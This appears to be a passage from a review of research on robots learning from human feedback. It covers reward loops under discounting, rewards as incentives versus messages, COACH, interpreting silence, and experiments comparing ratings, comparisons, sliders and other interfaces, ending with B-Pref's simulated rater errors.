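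To test the effect of discounting, Knox and Stone used the mountain car problem, in which a simulated car must drive back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Nineteen people had already trained the car with TAMER. Knox and Stone kept each person's reward model fixed and had another algorithm learn from it at 15 values of the discount factor γ. At γ = 1, the car never reached the top within the 400-step limit with any of the 19 models, and at γ = 0.99 it failed with 18 of them. For every model, the car collected more predicted reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the algorithm was working as designed. Knox and Stone watched five of the cars at γ = 1, and all five were driving in circuits.

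These people had trained a learner that looked only at the next reward, and they might have rewarded differently if they had seen the car circling. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in a grid world, where people trained the robot under the discount factor being tested. They concluded from both experiments that tasks ending at a goal require heavy discounting of human reward.

Their later paper describes another solution, which is to let the task continue. If the robot goes straight back to the start after reaching the goal, finishing no longer ends the praise. In the example above, a robot that receives +1 for every step of every attempt collects 1/(1 − γ) in total, or 100 at γ = 0.99, compared with 49.7 for the best loop. In several of Knox and Stone's user studies, robots learned successfully this way while taking distant rewards into account. But when the algorithm mainly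 updated the states near the robot's current position, people's positive rewards caused problems even in continuing tasks.

### Incentives or messages

Praise for every correct step makes more sense if the learner understands it as information. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) set out two hypotheses: people use rewards either as incentives for a learner that wants to collect them, or as messages to a learner that is trying to work out what the teacher wants. A loop of actions that earns a net reward is a serious mistake if rewards are incentives, because the learner can keep repeating it, but it does no harm if they are messages.

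Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, looked for such loops in the feedback of people recruited online. On a grid of nine tiles, a virtual dog had to walk two tiles up a path and then two tiles right into a house, without entering the four garden tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 different dogs take one step each, covering every possible move, and responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

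One possible loop goes up, up, right, down, down and left, passing through the garden and back to the start. Four of these steps are correct, including the one that leaves the garden, and two are wrong. If every correct step earned +1 and every wrong one −1, the dog would gain 2 points per round. The participants' actual feedback for the loop totaled 1.20 on average. Ho and colleagues also asked each participant which combinations of punishment and reward a dog would prefer to no feedback, and used the answers to judge the longer loops by that person's own standard. By this measure, 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one loop that a reward-seeking dog would exploit. A second group of 80 people gave similar results whether the scale used physical treatment or only scolding and praise.

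In the next experiments, people taught a single dog that the researchers had programmed to improve regardless of the feedback. After two perfect days, the six-step loop still earned 0.67 on average. After seven perfect days, it earned 0.19, no longer significantly different from zero. Praise for correct steps declined by about 0.05 a day but was still around 0.43 at the end, and at that rate it would have taken about nine more days to disappear.

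The strongest test involved three groups of 180 people, each of whom taught one of six learning algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised reward, and two treated feedback as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. Two of the groups taught dogs, and the third taught a virtual child who had to cross a room without stepping on the white carpet. People taught all six algorithms to stay on the path, but those who taught the reward maximisers were much less successful at getting them to the goal. These teachers watched their learners go back and forth for praise, but did not reduce the praise more than the other teachers did. The reward maximisers could be taught, since a simulated teacher that rewarded only arrival at the goal and punished wrong steps succeeded with all six algorithms.

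These results are strong evidence that people's feedback makes a poor incentive scheme, but weaker evidence about what people intend. Ho and colleagues mention that even researchers who understand reinforcement learning often create loops by mistake, so someone could intend an incentive and design it badly. Each session also allowed at most 100 responses, which may have been too few for people to work out what was going wrong. But Sarin, Ho and colleagues provide some independent support for the message hypothesis in *Punishment*. They found that people expect a punishment that conveys disapproval but costs the offender nothing to work as well as one that imposes a cost.

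People also use the same signal to mean different things. In the first experiment, 15 people gave feedback on whether each step was correct. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one in the wrong direction, as if to teach the dog where it was allowed to walk. An algorithm that treats every reward as a sign that the step was correct would misinterpret the second group's feedback, even though they applied a sensible rule consistently.

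### Better or worse than usual

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people judge a step on its own or against the learner's usual behavior. Online participants taught a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. They learned beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. During the first two attempts, the bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third attempt, every dog took the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback participants gave for the first step of that attempt, on a scale from −50 to 50.

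People who had seen a bad dog rewarded the step (mean 9.8, median 24), while those who had seen an alright dog or a good one punished it (means −18.3 and −10.8). The difference between the bad dog and the other two was statistically significant, though the paper does not state how many people took part. Earlier studies had found that people give less feedback as training goes on, which could be fatigue, but fatigue cannot easily explain why one group rewarded the same step that the others punished.

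MacGlashan and colleagues represent such feedback as an advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of the robot's usual behaviour in state s. Suppose that crossing the green tiles is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest route 10. The detour's advantage is then +5 for a dog that always crosses the green tiles, 0 for one that always takes the detour, and −5 for one that always takes the shortest route. A teacher who gives feedback based on advantage praises the detour at first and punishes it once the dog has learned the shortest route, even though its value to the teacher hasn't changed.

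The measured feedback fits this only roughly. The alright dog did nothing worse than usual, so it should have received about zero, but its average was the lowest of the three (though not significantly lower than the good dog's). Perhaps people lost patience when they saw the same detour for the third time. A contrast effect could also explain the praise for the bad dog, if the detour looked better after two walks through the green tiles. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, people went on praising a dog that had behaved perfectly for a week, although it had no advantage left to praise. Even so, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites MacGlashan and colleagues' work for the general claim that trainers reward improvement and that an advantage is the better way to represent their feedback. The evidence firmly supports the claim that feedback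 depends on the learner's behaviour, but not that it follows the advantage formula.

Their algorithm, COACH, applies the idea directly. After feedback f for action a in state s, it changes the numbers θ that determine the robot's behaviour by

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback changes nothing. The feedback need not be an exact advantage. On average the algorithm still moves in the right direction if the person subtracts any other standard from the action's value, as long as the standard does not depend on the action itself.

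The last swing's performance is such a standard. If Lena, the invented rater who compares each swing with the one before, graded the size of each improvement, her feedback would suit this kind of update and would only be noisier than Ruth's. When successive swings vary independently around the same average, the difference between two of them has twice the variance of a single swing, so its correlation with the later swing's quality is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

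MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. The trainer was a co-author, so the result shows how COACH performs with an expert but is little evidence of how it would perform with untrained users. TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget them. In one case, praise caused the forgetting. The trainer first rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying near a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it moved forward.

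For example, suppose that TAMER predicts a reward of 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward, and the trainer then rewards staying with only 1. If the algorithm moves its prediction for staying halfway towards the new reward, the prediction drops to 2.5, so moving forward now has the higher predicted reward. The trainer gave less praise because the robot had already learned what to do, but the algorithm treated the smaller reward as evidence that staying was worth less. Under COACH, by contrast, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

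Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can perform suboptimally under three types of feedback: ordinary rewards, judgments of whether an action is correct, and advantages. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three. This is useful because a designer rarely knows in advance which type a new user will give.

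### When people give no feedback

A teacher's silence can be evidence of what the teacher thinks, but COACH and Q-learning with human reward both treat it as no information. Loftin and colleagues developed an algorithm called SABL that estimates how often a particular teacher responds explicitly to correct and to incorrect actions, and uses these rates to interpret the teacher's silence.

A calculation with invented rates shows how much this can help. Suppose a teacher praises 90 per cent of correct actions but punishes only 20 per cent of wrong ones, and so is silent after 10 per cent of correct actions and 80 per cent of wrong ones. If correct and wrong actions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that an action followed by silence was wrong is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89 per cent. If the teacher instead praised 20 per cent of correct actions and punished 90 per cent of wrong ones,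 an action followed by silence would be 89 per cent likely to be correct.

People also stay silent when they are distracted or too slow to respond. If the first teacher looks away half the time, the probability that silence means a mistake falls to 62 per cent. A change in teaching style is more dangerous. Suppose the robot has improved and the same teacher now praises only 10 per cent of correct actions, because they have become routine. The true probability of a mistake after silence is then 47 per cent, but an algorithm that still uses the old rates would calculate it as 89 per cent and begin to abandon behaviour that the teacher likes. MacGlashan and colleagues criticise SABL for assuming that feedback does not depend on the learner's current behaviour. Still, Ho and colleagues report that studies, including Loftin and colleagues' work, found algorithms that treat feedback as a signal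 easier for people to teach.

### Which departures are noise

A rating that an algorithm cannot use may still be information rather than noise. One sign of this is that the rating becomes predictable with more knowledge of the situation. Praise for the empty bowl is predictable once the algorithm takes into account that the person is pointing at the next object, and feedback that changes sign as the dog improves is predictable once it takes into account the dog's earlier behaviour. Some of the mismatches that Yu and colleagues measured between two viewings of the same clips could also be information, because by the second viewing people knew how well the robot could do.

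Constant generosity is also predictable, but this bias doesn't help the robot learn which action is better. It can trap Q-learning in a loop. With COACH it cancels out on average, because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1 and so cannot all rise together. Choosing a suitable algorithm can therefore remove this bias without correcting the ratings. People's reaction delay is also partly predictable. MacGlashan and colleagues put it at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and COACH allows for it by applying each reward to a slightly earlier action.

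Slips of the finger and lapses of attention are noise in the strict sense, because they remain unpredictable however much information the algorithm has. Encouragement after a failed attempt is harder to classify. The teacher means it sincerely, and a human pupil might need it, but a robot cannot get discouraged and can learn nothing from it about how to move. For the purpose of teaching the task, encouragement is a bias, because kind teachers make the same error repeatedly.

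### How the robot's behaviour changes the teacher

If people adapt their feedback to the learner, their teaching should depend on what the robot does and what they believe about it. Human pairs are a useful comparison because people can teach each other in words instead of numbers. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), one person in each of 104 pairs taught the other over ten games by writing freely. Teachers evaluated the learner's performance in 63 per cent of the games, described what was good or bad about particular features in 34 per cent, and gave direct orders in only 6 per cent. They began with descriptions that corrected specific behaviour and turned to evaluation as the learner's score improved. A robot that accepts only scores therefore misses the descriptions people prefer to give at the start, when it has most to learn.

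This pattern fits what Huang and colleagues observed in 2024, when people switched from evaluating a salad-making robot to instructing it after it made a mistake. The more serious people thought the mistake was, the shorter the part of the video they marked (rank correlation −0.29). They also took longer to respond, but this correlation was weaker (0.14). A score for the whole attempt cannot correct one moment of a movement. But words are not always more useful to a robot. Many of the typed comments only named the mistake, such as onions spilled outside the bowl, and did not say how to avoid it.

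People's beliefs about how the robot learns also matter. In *What you need to know about a learning robot*, Beierling, Richter and colleagues (2023) asked nine experts to explain PI-BB, the optimiser described earlier, to a lay audience. They then had ten people without a technical background train a minigolf-playing arm by marking which of its strokes they liked, and discussed a video of the session with each of them. The ten people understood that the algorithm varied the strokes at random and received their ratings, but not how it used the ratings. The experts regarded the mean as a central concept, but it did not appear in the lay users' shared account of the algorithm. The people who were surprised when Pepper missed after a hit lacked the same concept. The experts' explanations did not solve the problem, because lay readers could not follow most of them.

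Feedback can correct such beliefs, as explanations can. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle similar to Sudoku. In each of up to 25 rounds, a person showed the robot three tokens and typed what they wanted it to learn. The robot could see only the tokens, so three blue ones, for example, taught it the concept "blue" whatever the person had typed. One group of 50 then received a score based on how well the robot's new concepts matched their stated intention. A second group was told only whether the robot had learned anything, and a third received no such feedback.

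Out of 13 possible concepts, the robots learned 10.52 on average in the first group, 9.54 in the second and 8.88 in the third. The first group clearly did better than the third. Its lead over the second was barely significant in a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the expected direction, and would not have been significant in the usual two-sided test. The first group also gave a score, while the second answered only yes or no, so the extra detail may have helped the first group more than the reference to their intentions did.

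The participants' own answers do not support Richter and colleagues' conclusion that the score improved people's understanding of the robot. When asked whether they had a correct idea of how the robot learned, the first group averaged 2.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the other two groups at 2.24 and 2.28. The first group may have learned which combinations of tokens worked without learning why. The participants taught by demonstration, and nobody has yet tested whether a similar score would help people who teach with rewards.

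## Experiments comparing stars, comparisons, sliders and other interfaces

A designer can also change what people enter: stars, a choice between two swings, a slider position, or several buttons at once. In theory, a rating carries more information than a comparison. A five-star rating has five possible values (at most 2.3 bits) and needs one roll-out, while a comparison has two possible outcomes (one bit) and needs two. Ten ratings also place ten swings on one scale, whereas five comparisons of separate pairs don't show how swings in different pairs compare.

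Ratings require a stable personal scale. When a person compares two swings seen one after the other, their general tendency to rate high cancels out, and so does nearly all of the drift in their standard, because both affect the two swings equally. However, *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a comparison doesn't show how much better the winner was, and that a person who sees two poor attempts can't say that both were poor.

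### When people compare better than they score

Which format gives better results depends on how large people's errors are in each. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) measured these errors in seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. Some people gave a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities, and others said which of two items had the higher number. To make the formats comparable, the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

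| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
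| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The taglines and search results had no correct answers, so those percentages show how often people disagreed with each other. Comparing was faster and produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. If people compared two items by silently scoring each, the error rates should have been about the same, so people probably judge the difference more directly. The times are less conclusive, because the comparison version presented items in pairs and may have required fewer answers.

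Fewer errors per answer are not enough to make comparisons the better choice, because each comparison also carries less information. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the error in a score, and σ_o that of the error in the difference a person perceives when comparing. For n scores spread evenly over d items, Shah and colleagues show that the average squared error of the best estimate is dσ_c²/n. For n comparisons, it lies between

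0.0008 κ dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) dσ_o²/n, where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o))

B is the furthest an item's quality can be from the average, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x standard deviations. All three expressions contain the same factor d/n, so which format is better depends on the noise in a single judgment, not on the number of items or judgments. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) extends this result to a broader class of models of how people compare items.

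The bounds are too far apart to settle most real cases. If B equals σ_o, they guarantee that comparisons are better only when σ_c is more than 100 times as large as σ_o, and that scores are better only when σ_c is less than half a per cent of σ_o. For items of nearly equal quality, a direct calculation gives a more useful threshold. Near a tie, a comparison keeps 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of the information in a numerical difference with the same error. With many judgments spread evenly over the items, comparisons then beat the same number of scores if

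σ_o < √(4/π) σ_c ≈ 1.13 σ_c

Someone who compares two items by scoring each in their head would have comparison noise σ_o of 1.41σ_c, where σ_c is the noise in a single score, and would do better to report the scores. Robot experiments are often limited more by the number of roll-outs than by the number of human judgments. Each comparison uses two roll-outs, so for the same number of roll-outs, the threshold below which comparisons are better falls to about 0.80σ_c.

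Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values in three tasks from the answers of five randomly chosen people per format, and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons gave a much smaller squared error for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat smaller one for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), but a marginally larger one for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks, which matters for an optimiser such as CMA-ES because it uses only the order. The researchers advise designers to try both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing. This is good advice for robots too, because comparing may have a smaller advantage when people judge a robot's performance. Most people can see how far a ball is from a cup, whereas few can put a number on the pitch of a note.

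### Stars against comparisons with Pepper

Hindemith and colleagues randomly assigned 30 people with little experience of robots, on average 25 years old, to teach a physical Pepper robot the ball-in-cup game using either stars or comparisons. Pepper's first swing fell short of the cup. Each session ended after five hits in a row or after 80 roll-outs.

PI-BB received the star ratings in batches of ten. A simpler optimiser received the comparisons. It drew one random change, then added it to the current mean to produce one swing and subtracted it to produce the other. The swing the person preferred became the new mean. In both groups, exploration shrank at the same rate per roll-out. In a second study, the researchers ran each optimiser 30 times using distances measured by cameras instead of human judgments.

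| Measure (average) | People, stars | People, comparisons | Cameras, batches of ten | Cameras, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-out of the first hit | 36.0 | 18.9 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Hits as a share of roll-outs | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

With human teachers, comparisons led to an earlier first hit (p < 0.01) and a higher share of hits (p < 0.05) than stars. With cameras, stars led to the higher share of hits (p < 0.05), and the timing of the first hit did not differ significantly. Eight people in the star group and three in the comparison group never reached five hits in a row, though only one person in each group failed to teach the skill. People did not notice the advantage of comparisons, and their questionnaire ratings of workload, usability, satisfaction and the robot's competence did not differ significantly between the groups.

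Hindemith and colleagues attribute the better results with comparisons to the human teachers, because the cameras had done better with the other optimiser. They did not test this reversal, but their averages and standard deviations are enough to do so. With comparisons, the share of hits was 0.12 higher when people taught and 0.06 lower when cameras did. These two effects differ by 0.18, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.06 to 0.30, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance even with only 15 people per group.

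It is less clear that people's skill at comparing is the reason. The robot responded immediately after each comparison, but it responded to stars only after ten roll-outs. One person in the star group reported giving strict ratings to make the robot change its movement and being disappointed when it did not. A camera's ratings don't depend on how the robot responds, so the camera runs cannot show whether people were better at comparing or just taught better when they could see the effect of each answer. A fairer test would ask people to rate both swings in a pair with stars and then immediately move the mean to the swing with more stars.

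The optimisers also differ in how many errors they can tolerate. Suppose again that quality changes linearly across the search region. With a perfect judge of pairs, each comparison then improves the mean by 0.80 standard deviations of the exploration, which adds up to about 20 initial standard deviations over 40 steps as the exploration shrinks. In a batch of ten, the best swing is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so eight batches can improve the mean by at most about 8.2 initial standard deviations as the exploration shrinks. Someone who chose the better swing only 70 per cent of the time would therefore improve the mean about as much with pairs as a perfect rater could with batches.

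This tolerance has a drawback, because the winning swing also includes random changes in other directions. Over a session, these add up to about 4.2 initial standard deviations per direction with pairs, but at most 2.0 with batches. That might be why, when cameras did the judging, pairs produced the first hit about as early as batches but fewer hits overall. Cameras make few mistakes, so the camera runs show how the optimisers perform with accurate judgments, not how well they cope with human errors.

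Tolerance cannot fully explain the result, because people also did better than the cameras when both used the same pairwise optimiser (0.30 against 0.19). People may have judged balls that bounced off the rim more sensibly than the cameras did. The comparison group also watched each roll-out 1.14 times on average, against 1.02 in the star group, and a second viewing could reveal whether a hit was lucky. However, the number of replays did not correlate significantly with success.

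According to the paper's text, ten people in the star group became stricter after the first hit, but its table of interview results shows only six who changed their strategy, against none of 14 in the comparison group. The printed test statistic is 15.52. A recalculation gives 14.2 for ten people and 7.1 for six, so the printed value is closer to the result for ten. The difference between the groups is significant either way. These drifting standards may still have played a smaller part than one might expect, because a change between batches does not affect PI-BB. The damage would mostly be limited to the batch with the first hit, in which a near miss might already have received five stars.

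### How many steps a scale should have

White and colleagues tested rating scales with numbers of classes other than the conventional five. A person watches clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and sorts them into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". A reward model learns to predict these classes. It adds up its predicted rewards for each clip, rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1, and sets the boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the person put there. A generous rater gets a wide top class, so the method can accommodate a constant bias as long as the person still uses several classes.

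If R is a clip's rescaled total and class i runs from R_i to R_{i+1}, the predicted probability of that class is

Q(i) = exp(−k(R − R_i)(R − R_{i+1})) / Σ_j exp(−k(R − R_j)(R − R_{j+1}))

The constant k sets how precise people's ratings are in the model. With five equal classes and k = 30, a clip in the exact middle of the scale has a 62 per cent chance of a middle rating and a 19 per cent chance of each neighbouring one. Slips to the next class are therefore normal in the model, while slips from one end of the scale to the other are very unlikely.

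In the test with a human rater, one of the researchers taught a simulated runner called Cheetah three times with each number of classes from two to eight. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people struggle to give each class a clear meaning when there are too many. But the number of classes also affected learning with simulated raters, which never made mistakes. More classes improved learning for a two-legged walker but made it worse for a four-legged robot. Extra classes could not have confused these raters, so part of the effect must come from the learning method.

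Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reduce this sensitivity by adjusting the software's settings. Replacing one mathematical function inside the neural network was enough to raise Cheetah's score with two classes from about 130 to almost 300. With all the settings adjusted together, the walker did as well as before or better, and its results varied less with the number of classes. The improvement is preliminary, because the researchers describe the work as unfinished, used only simulated raters, and tested the combined settings across different numbers of classes only on the walker. Some adjustments also did not help by themselves. With the learning rate the researchers eventually chose, the walker scored 836 with four classes but 583 with six.

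None of this shows how many stars suit an untrained person. White and colleagues studied 20 non-experts, but with only two rating classes. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. They gave more answers per minute when rating (14.0 ratings versus 8.7 comparisons), but judged more clips per minute when comparing (17.4 versus 14.0), because each comparison involves two clips.

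The robots learned about as well from ratings as from comparisons, or better. Ratings had a more consistent lead only among the best three of the seven people in each of two tasks, which is weak evidence because the researchers selected those people by their results. Participants found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging, yet liked the two methods equally.

### Sliders for the size of a preference

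A slider can restore some of the information that a comparison loses. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two robot movements with a slider between them. The middle meant no preference, and the ends meant a strong preference for one movement. Without random error, the position is

ψ = (r(P) − r(Q)) / β, limited to the range from −1 to 1

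Here r(P) and r(Q) are the values of the two movements to the person, and β is the difference at which that person pushes the slider all the way. If the movements are worth 5 and 3 and β is 4, the slider goes halfway towards the first. A plain choice would show only that the first is worth more. Each person still has their own scale, but it applies to differences, so being stricter about both movements equally doesn't change the result. The algorithm estimates β along with the person's preferences.

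In two online experiments, with 18 and 14 people, participants compared ways for a robot arm to serve a drink. The movements differed in the drink, speed, height and route past a pan on a stove. For each method, participants answered ten questions, either with the slider or by choosing the first movement, the second, or "about equal". The researchers then measured how well the learned preferences predicted ten further slider answers. The slider did much better (a log-likelihood of −36.2 against −51.2 with random questions, and −28.8 against −46.0 with questions chosen to be informative). If these are natural logarithms, the slider model gave each new answer roughly five times the probability that the choice model did. The advantage remained when the test included some plain choices.

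The better predictions did not lead to a robot that people liked more. Participants rated the movement that the robot predicted they would like best. In the first experiment, they gave it 3.6 out of 5 when the robot had learned from the slider and 3.9 when it had learned from choices. In the second, the ratings were 4.5 and 4.2. Neither difference was significant. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good movement in such a simple task. A slider may be more useful when a robot must also rank mediocre options, for example because its preferred route is blocked.

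People found the slider harder to use (3.8 against 4.5 for ease in the first experiment, and 3.6 against 4.6 in the second) and did not find it more expressive. Their answers were also noisy, with a best-fitting standard deviation of 0.35 in a pilot study, on a scale from −1 to 1. The main simulations had assumed 0.1. Participants had written down their preferences beforehand to make their answers more consistent, so an owner at home might be less consistent.

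### Extra buttons

Beierling and Vollmer tested whether the separate controls on their minigolf robot improved learning. In the version of the study published in 2025, 15 people used only the basic interface. Another 18 also had the controls described earlier (for guidance, exploration and returning to a saved stroke). This second group could also mark a stroke as something to avoid, change the speed, or demonstrate a stroke by hand. Each participant judged 40 pairs of strokes.

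In the basic interface, people saw two strokes and could give a heart to either, both or neither. The program scored each stroke 100 with a heart and −100 without, so participants were effectively rating each one as good or bad while seeing it next to another, rather than purely comparing the two. This solves the problem of two poor attempts that White and colleagues describe, but participants again need an absolute standard.

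With the extra buttons, the robot hit the hole with 25.6 of its 80 strokes on average, compared with 8.3 without them (p = 0.001). The first success came after 17.6 strokes, compared with 34.6, though this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). People with the extra buttons were also more satisfied (4.2 against 3.3 out of 5). By chance, half of them had a degree, compared with a fifth of the others, but this seems unlikely to explain a threefold difference in hits.

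It is harder to tell which button helped. The guidance button increased a stroke's reward from 100 to 150 points and made older rewards fade faster. It was among the most popular, but its use had no measurable relation to success. Hits correlated weakly with speed (0.24) and exploration (−0.21), although people rated the exploration control as the least useful. These correlations do not establish causation, because people may have turned exploration down after the robot had started to succeed. Only two people completed a demonstration.

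The speed control bypassed learning by playing the finished movement faster or slower. A person who saw the ball stop short of the hole could correct this at once, while a person in the other group could only withhold a heart and hope for a faster stroke. Part of the benefit may therefore come from direct control of the robot and not from better feedback. This hardly matters to someone who only wants the robot to play minigolf, but it limits what the study shows about how people rate.

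### The same pairs in a headset and on a screen

People's answers could also depend on how they see the robot. de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, asked 31 people to compare routes that a small wheeled robot took around obstacles and past a standing person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs in a virtual-reality headset, in a video from above, and in a video from the standing person's viewpoint. Their preferences matched in 69.2 per cent of cases between the headset and the video from above, 68.6 per cent between the headset and the first-person video, and 67.0 per cent between the two videos.

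de Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the interface. But nobody judged the same pair twice in the same interface, so ordinary inconsistency could also explain the mismatches. If people gave the opposite of their usual answer 19 per cent of the time, they would agree with themselves in 69 per cent of cases without any effect of the interface. In the chatbot study described earlier, people who compared the same responses again after three days agreed with themselves about equally often (68 per cent). The headset and the first-person video also showed the robot from the same position, yet agreed no better than the headset and the view from above.

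Some results suggest that the interface affected people's choices. When answers differed, people tended to choose shorter and straighter routes on the screen than in the headset, and sometimes routes closer to the person. The researchers did not test these differences for significance. They also trained a robot on the answers from each interface. The robot trained on headset answers kept 1.33 metres from the person on average, and the one trained on answers from the overhead view kept 1.20 metres. They reported only one trained robot per interface, so this gap could come from run-to-run variation in training. Participants felt more confident in their judgments in the headset, but the study did not repeat a block of pairs in each interface, so it cannot show whether they were also more consistent.

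### A check from machine translation

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) measured both how consistently people judged machine translations and how useful their judgments were for learning. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, while 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Each student judged a quarter of the items twice. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

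| Judgments | Agreement with oneself | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Ratings, standardised for each person | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Comparisons | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Standardised ratings, eight steadiest people | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Comparisons, five steadiest people | 0.73 | 0.39 |

People were somewhat more consistent when comparing translations than when rating them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16). Standardising the ratings, by subtracting each person's average and dividing by their standard deviation, significantly improved agreement between people. It puts generous and strict raters on the same scale. Comparisons have no equivalent correction, and students who choose translations by different criteria will continue to disagree.

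Ratings were nevertheless easier to learn from. A reward model trained on standardised ratings predicted translation quality better than one trained on comparisons. When the researchers used the ratings-based model to train the translation system, the system's score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, rose by more than one point. One likely reason ratings worked better is that the same translations yielded 800 ratings but only 400 comparisons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later noted that others had promoted comparisons for training text summarisers without evaluating how reliable those comparisons were.

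### Why the studies disagree on the best format

Much of the disagreement comes from how hard it is to give a score. Few people have a good sense of the distance between two cities in miles, so comparing was faster and led to fewer errors. Pressing "good" or "bad" takes almost no thought, so comparison is slower there because raters have to watch a second clip. Rating a ball's closeness to a cup out of five stars is probably between these two in difficulty.

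How researchers process the scores afterwards matters just as much. When they pool raw ratings from many people, differences in how generously people rate count as errors, which favours comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues removed those differences by standardising each person's ratings, and White and colleagues by fitting the class boundaries to each person. With PI-BB and a single teacher, such differences hardly matter. Once an algorithm has corrected for them, ratings still have the advantage of putting every attempt on a common scale. Something else must therefore explain the better results with comparisons on Pepper, plausibly the immediate response to each answer.

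The best format may also change during learning. Early attempts differ enough for a quick rating to separate them well, but later ones cluster at the top of the scale. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) studied this trade-off in experiments where a comparison used as much of the feedback budget as three or eight ratings. Ratings quickly gave a rough picture of all the items but did not reliably separate the best ones, so comparisons among those became worth the extra budget. White and colleagues similarly propose starting with ratings and refining the result with comparisons.

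Such a combination would suit Pepper's sessions, in which some people gave near misses the same five stars as hits. But comparisons also become less reliable when the attempts are similar. Three people who taught Pepper by comparison complained that the movements were too similar, and the students found similar translations the hardest to compare. Switching to comparisons late in a session would help most if the robot also kept its attempts different enough for a person to see which was better.

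## Simulated raters and algorithms designed for noisy ratings

Researchers who want to test such a combination rarely ask people for all the ratings. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), simulated robot arms learned from 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, or 10,000 comparisons in a million-step run. At the 8.7 comparisons per minute that White and colleagues' participants managed, one run would take a person about 19 hours, and Cao and colleagues repeated each run ten times. They used a program as the rater instead. The program adds up a hand-written reward, hidden from the learner, over each of two short segments of behaviour and chooses the segment with the higher total, called the return.

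A perfect simulated rater makes it easy to compare algorithms, but it cannot show how well they work with human raters. According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, researchers tested fewer than half of the comparison-based algorithms from 2012 to 2024 with people other than themselves.

### Five simulated errors

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) proposed a more realistic benchmark, *B-Pref*, whose simulated raters make five kinds of error. Let R_A and R_B be the returns of segments A and B.

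| Error | What the simulated rater does |
|---|---|
| Stochastic choice | Prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B))) |
| Mistake | Reverses its answer with probability ε |
| Short-sightedness | Replaces each return by Σ γ^(H−t) r_t, where H is the last step and γ is below 1 |
| Skipped answer | Gives no answer if the larger of R_A and R_B is below a threshold |
| Equal answer | Calls the segments equal if R_A and R_B differ by less than a threshold |

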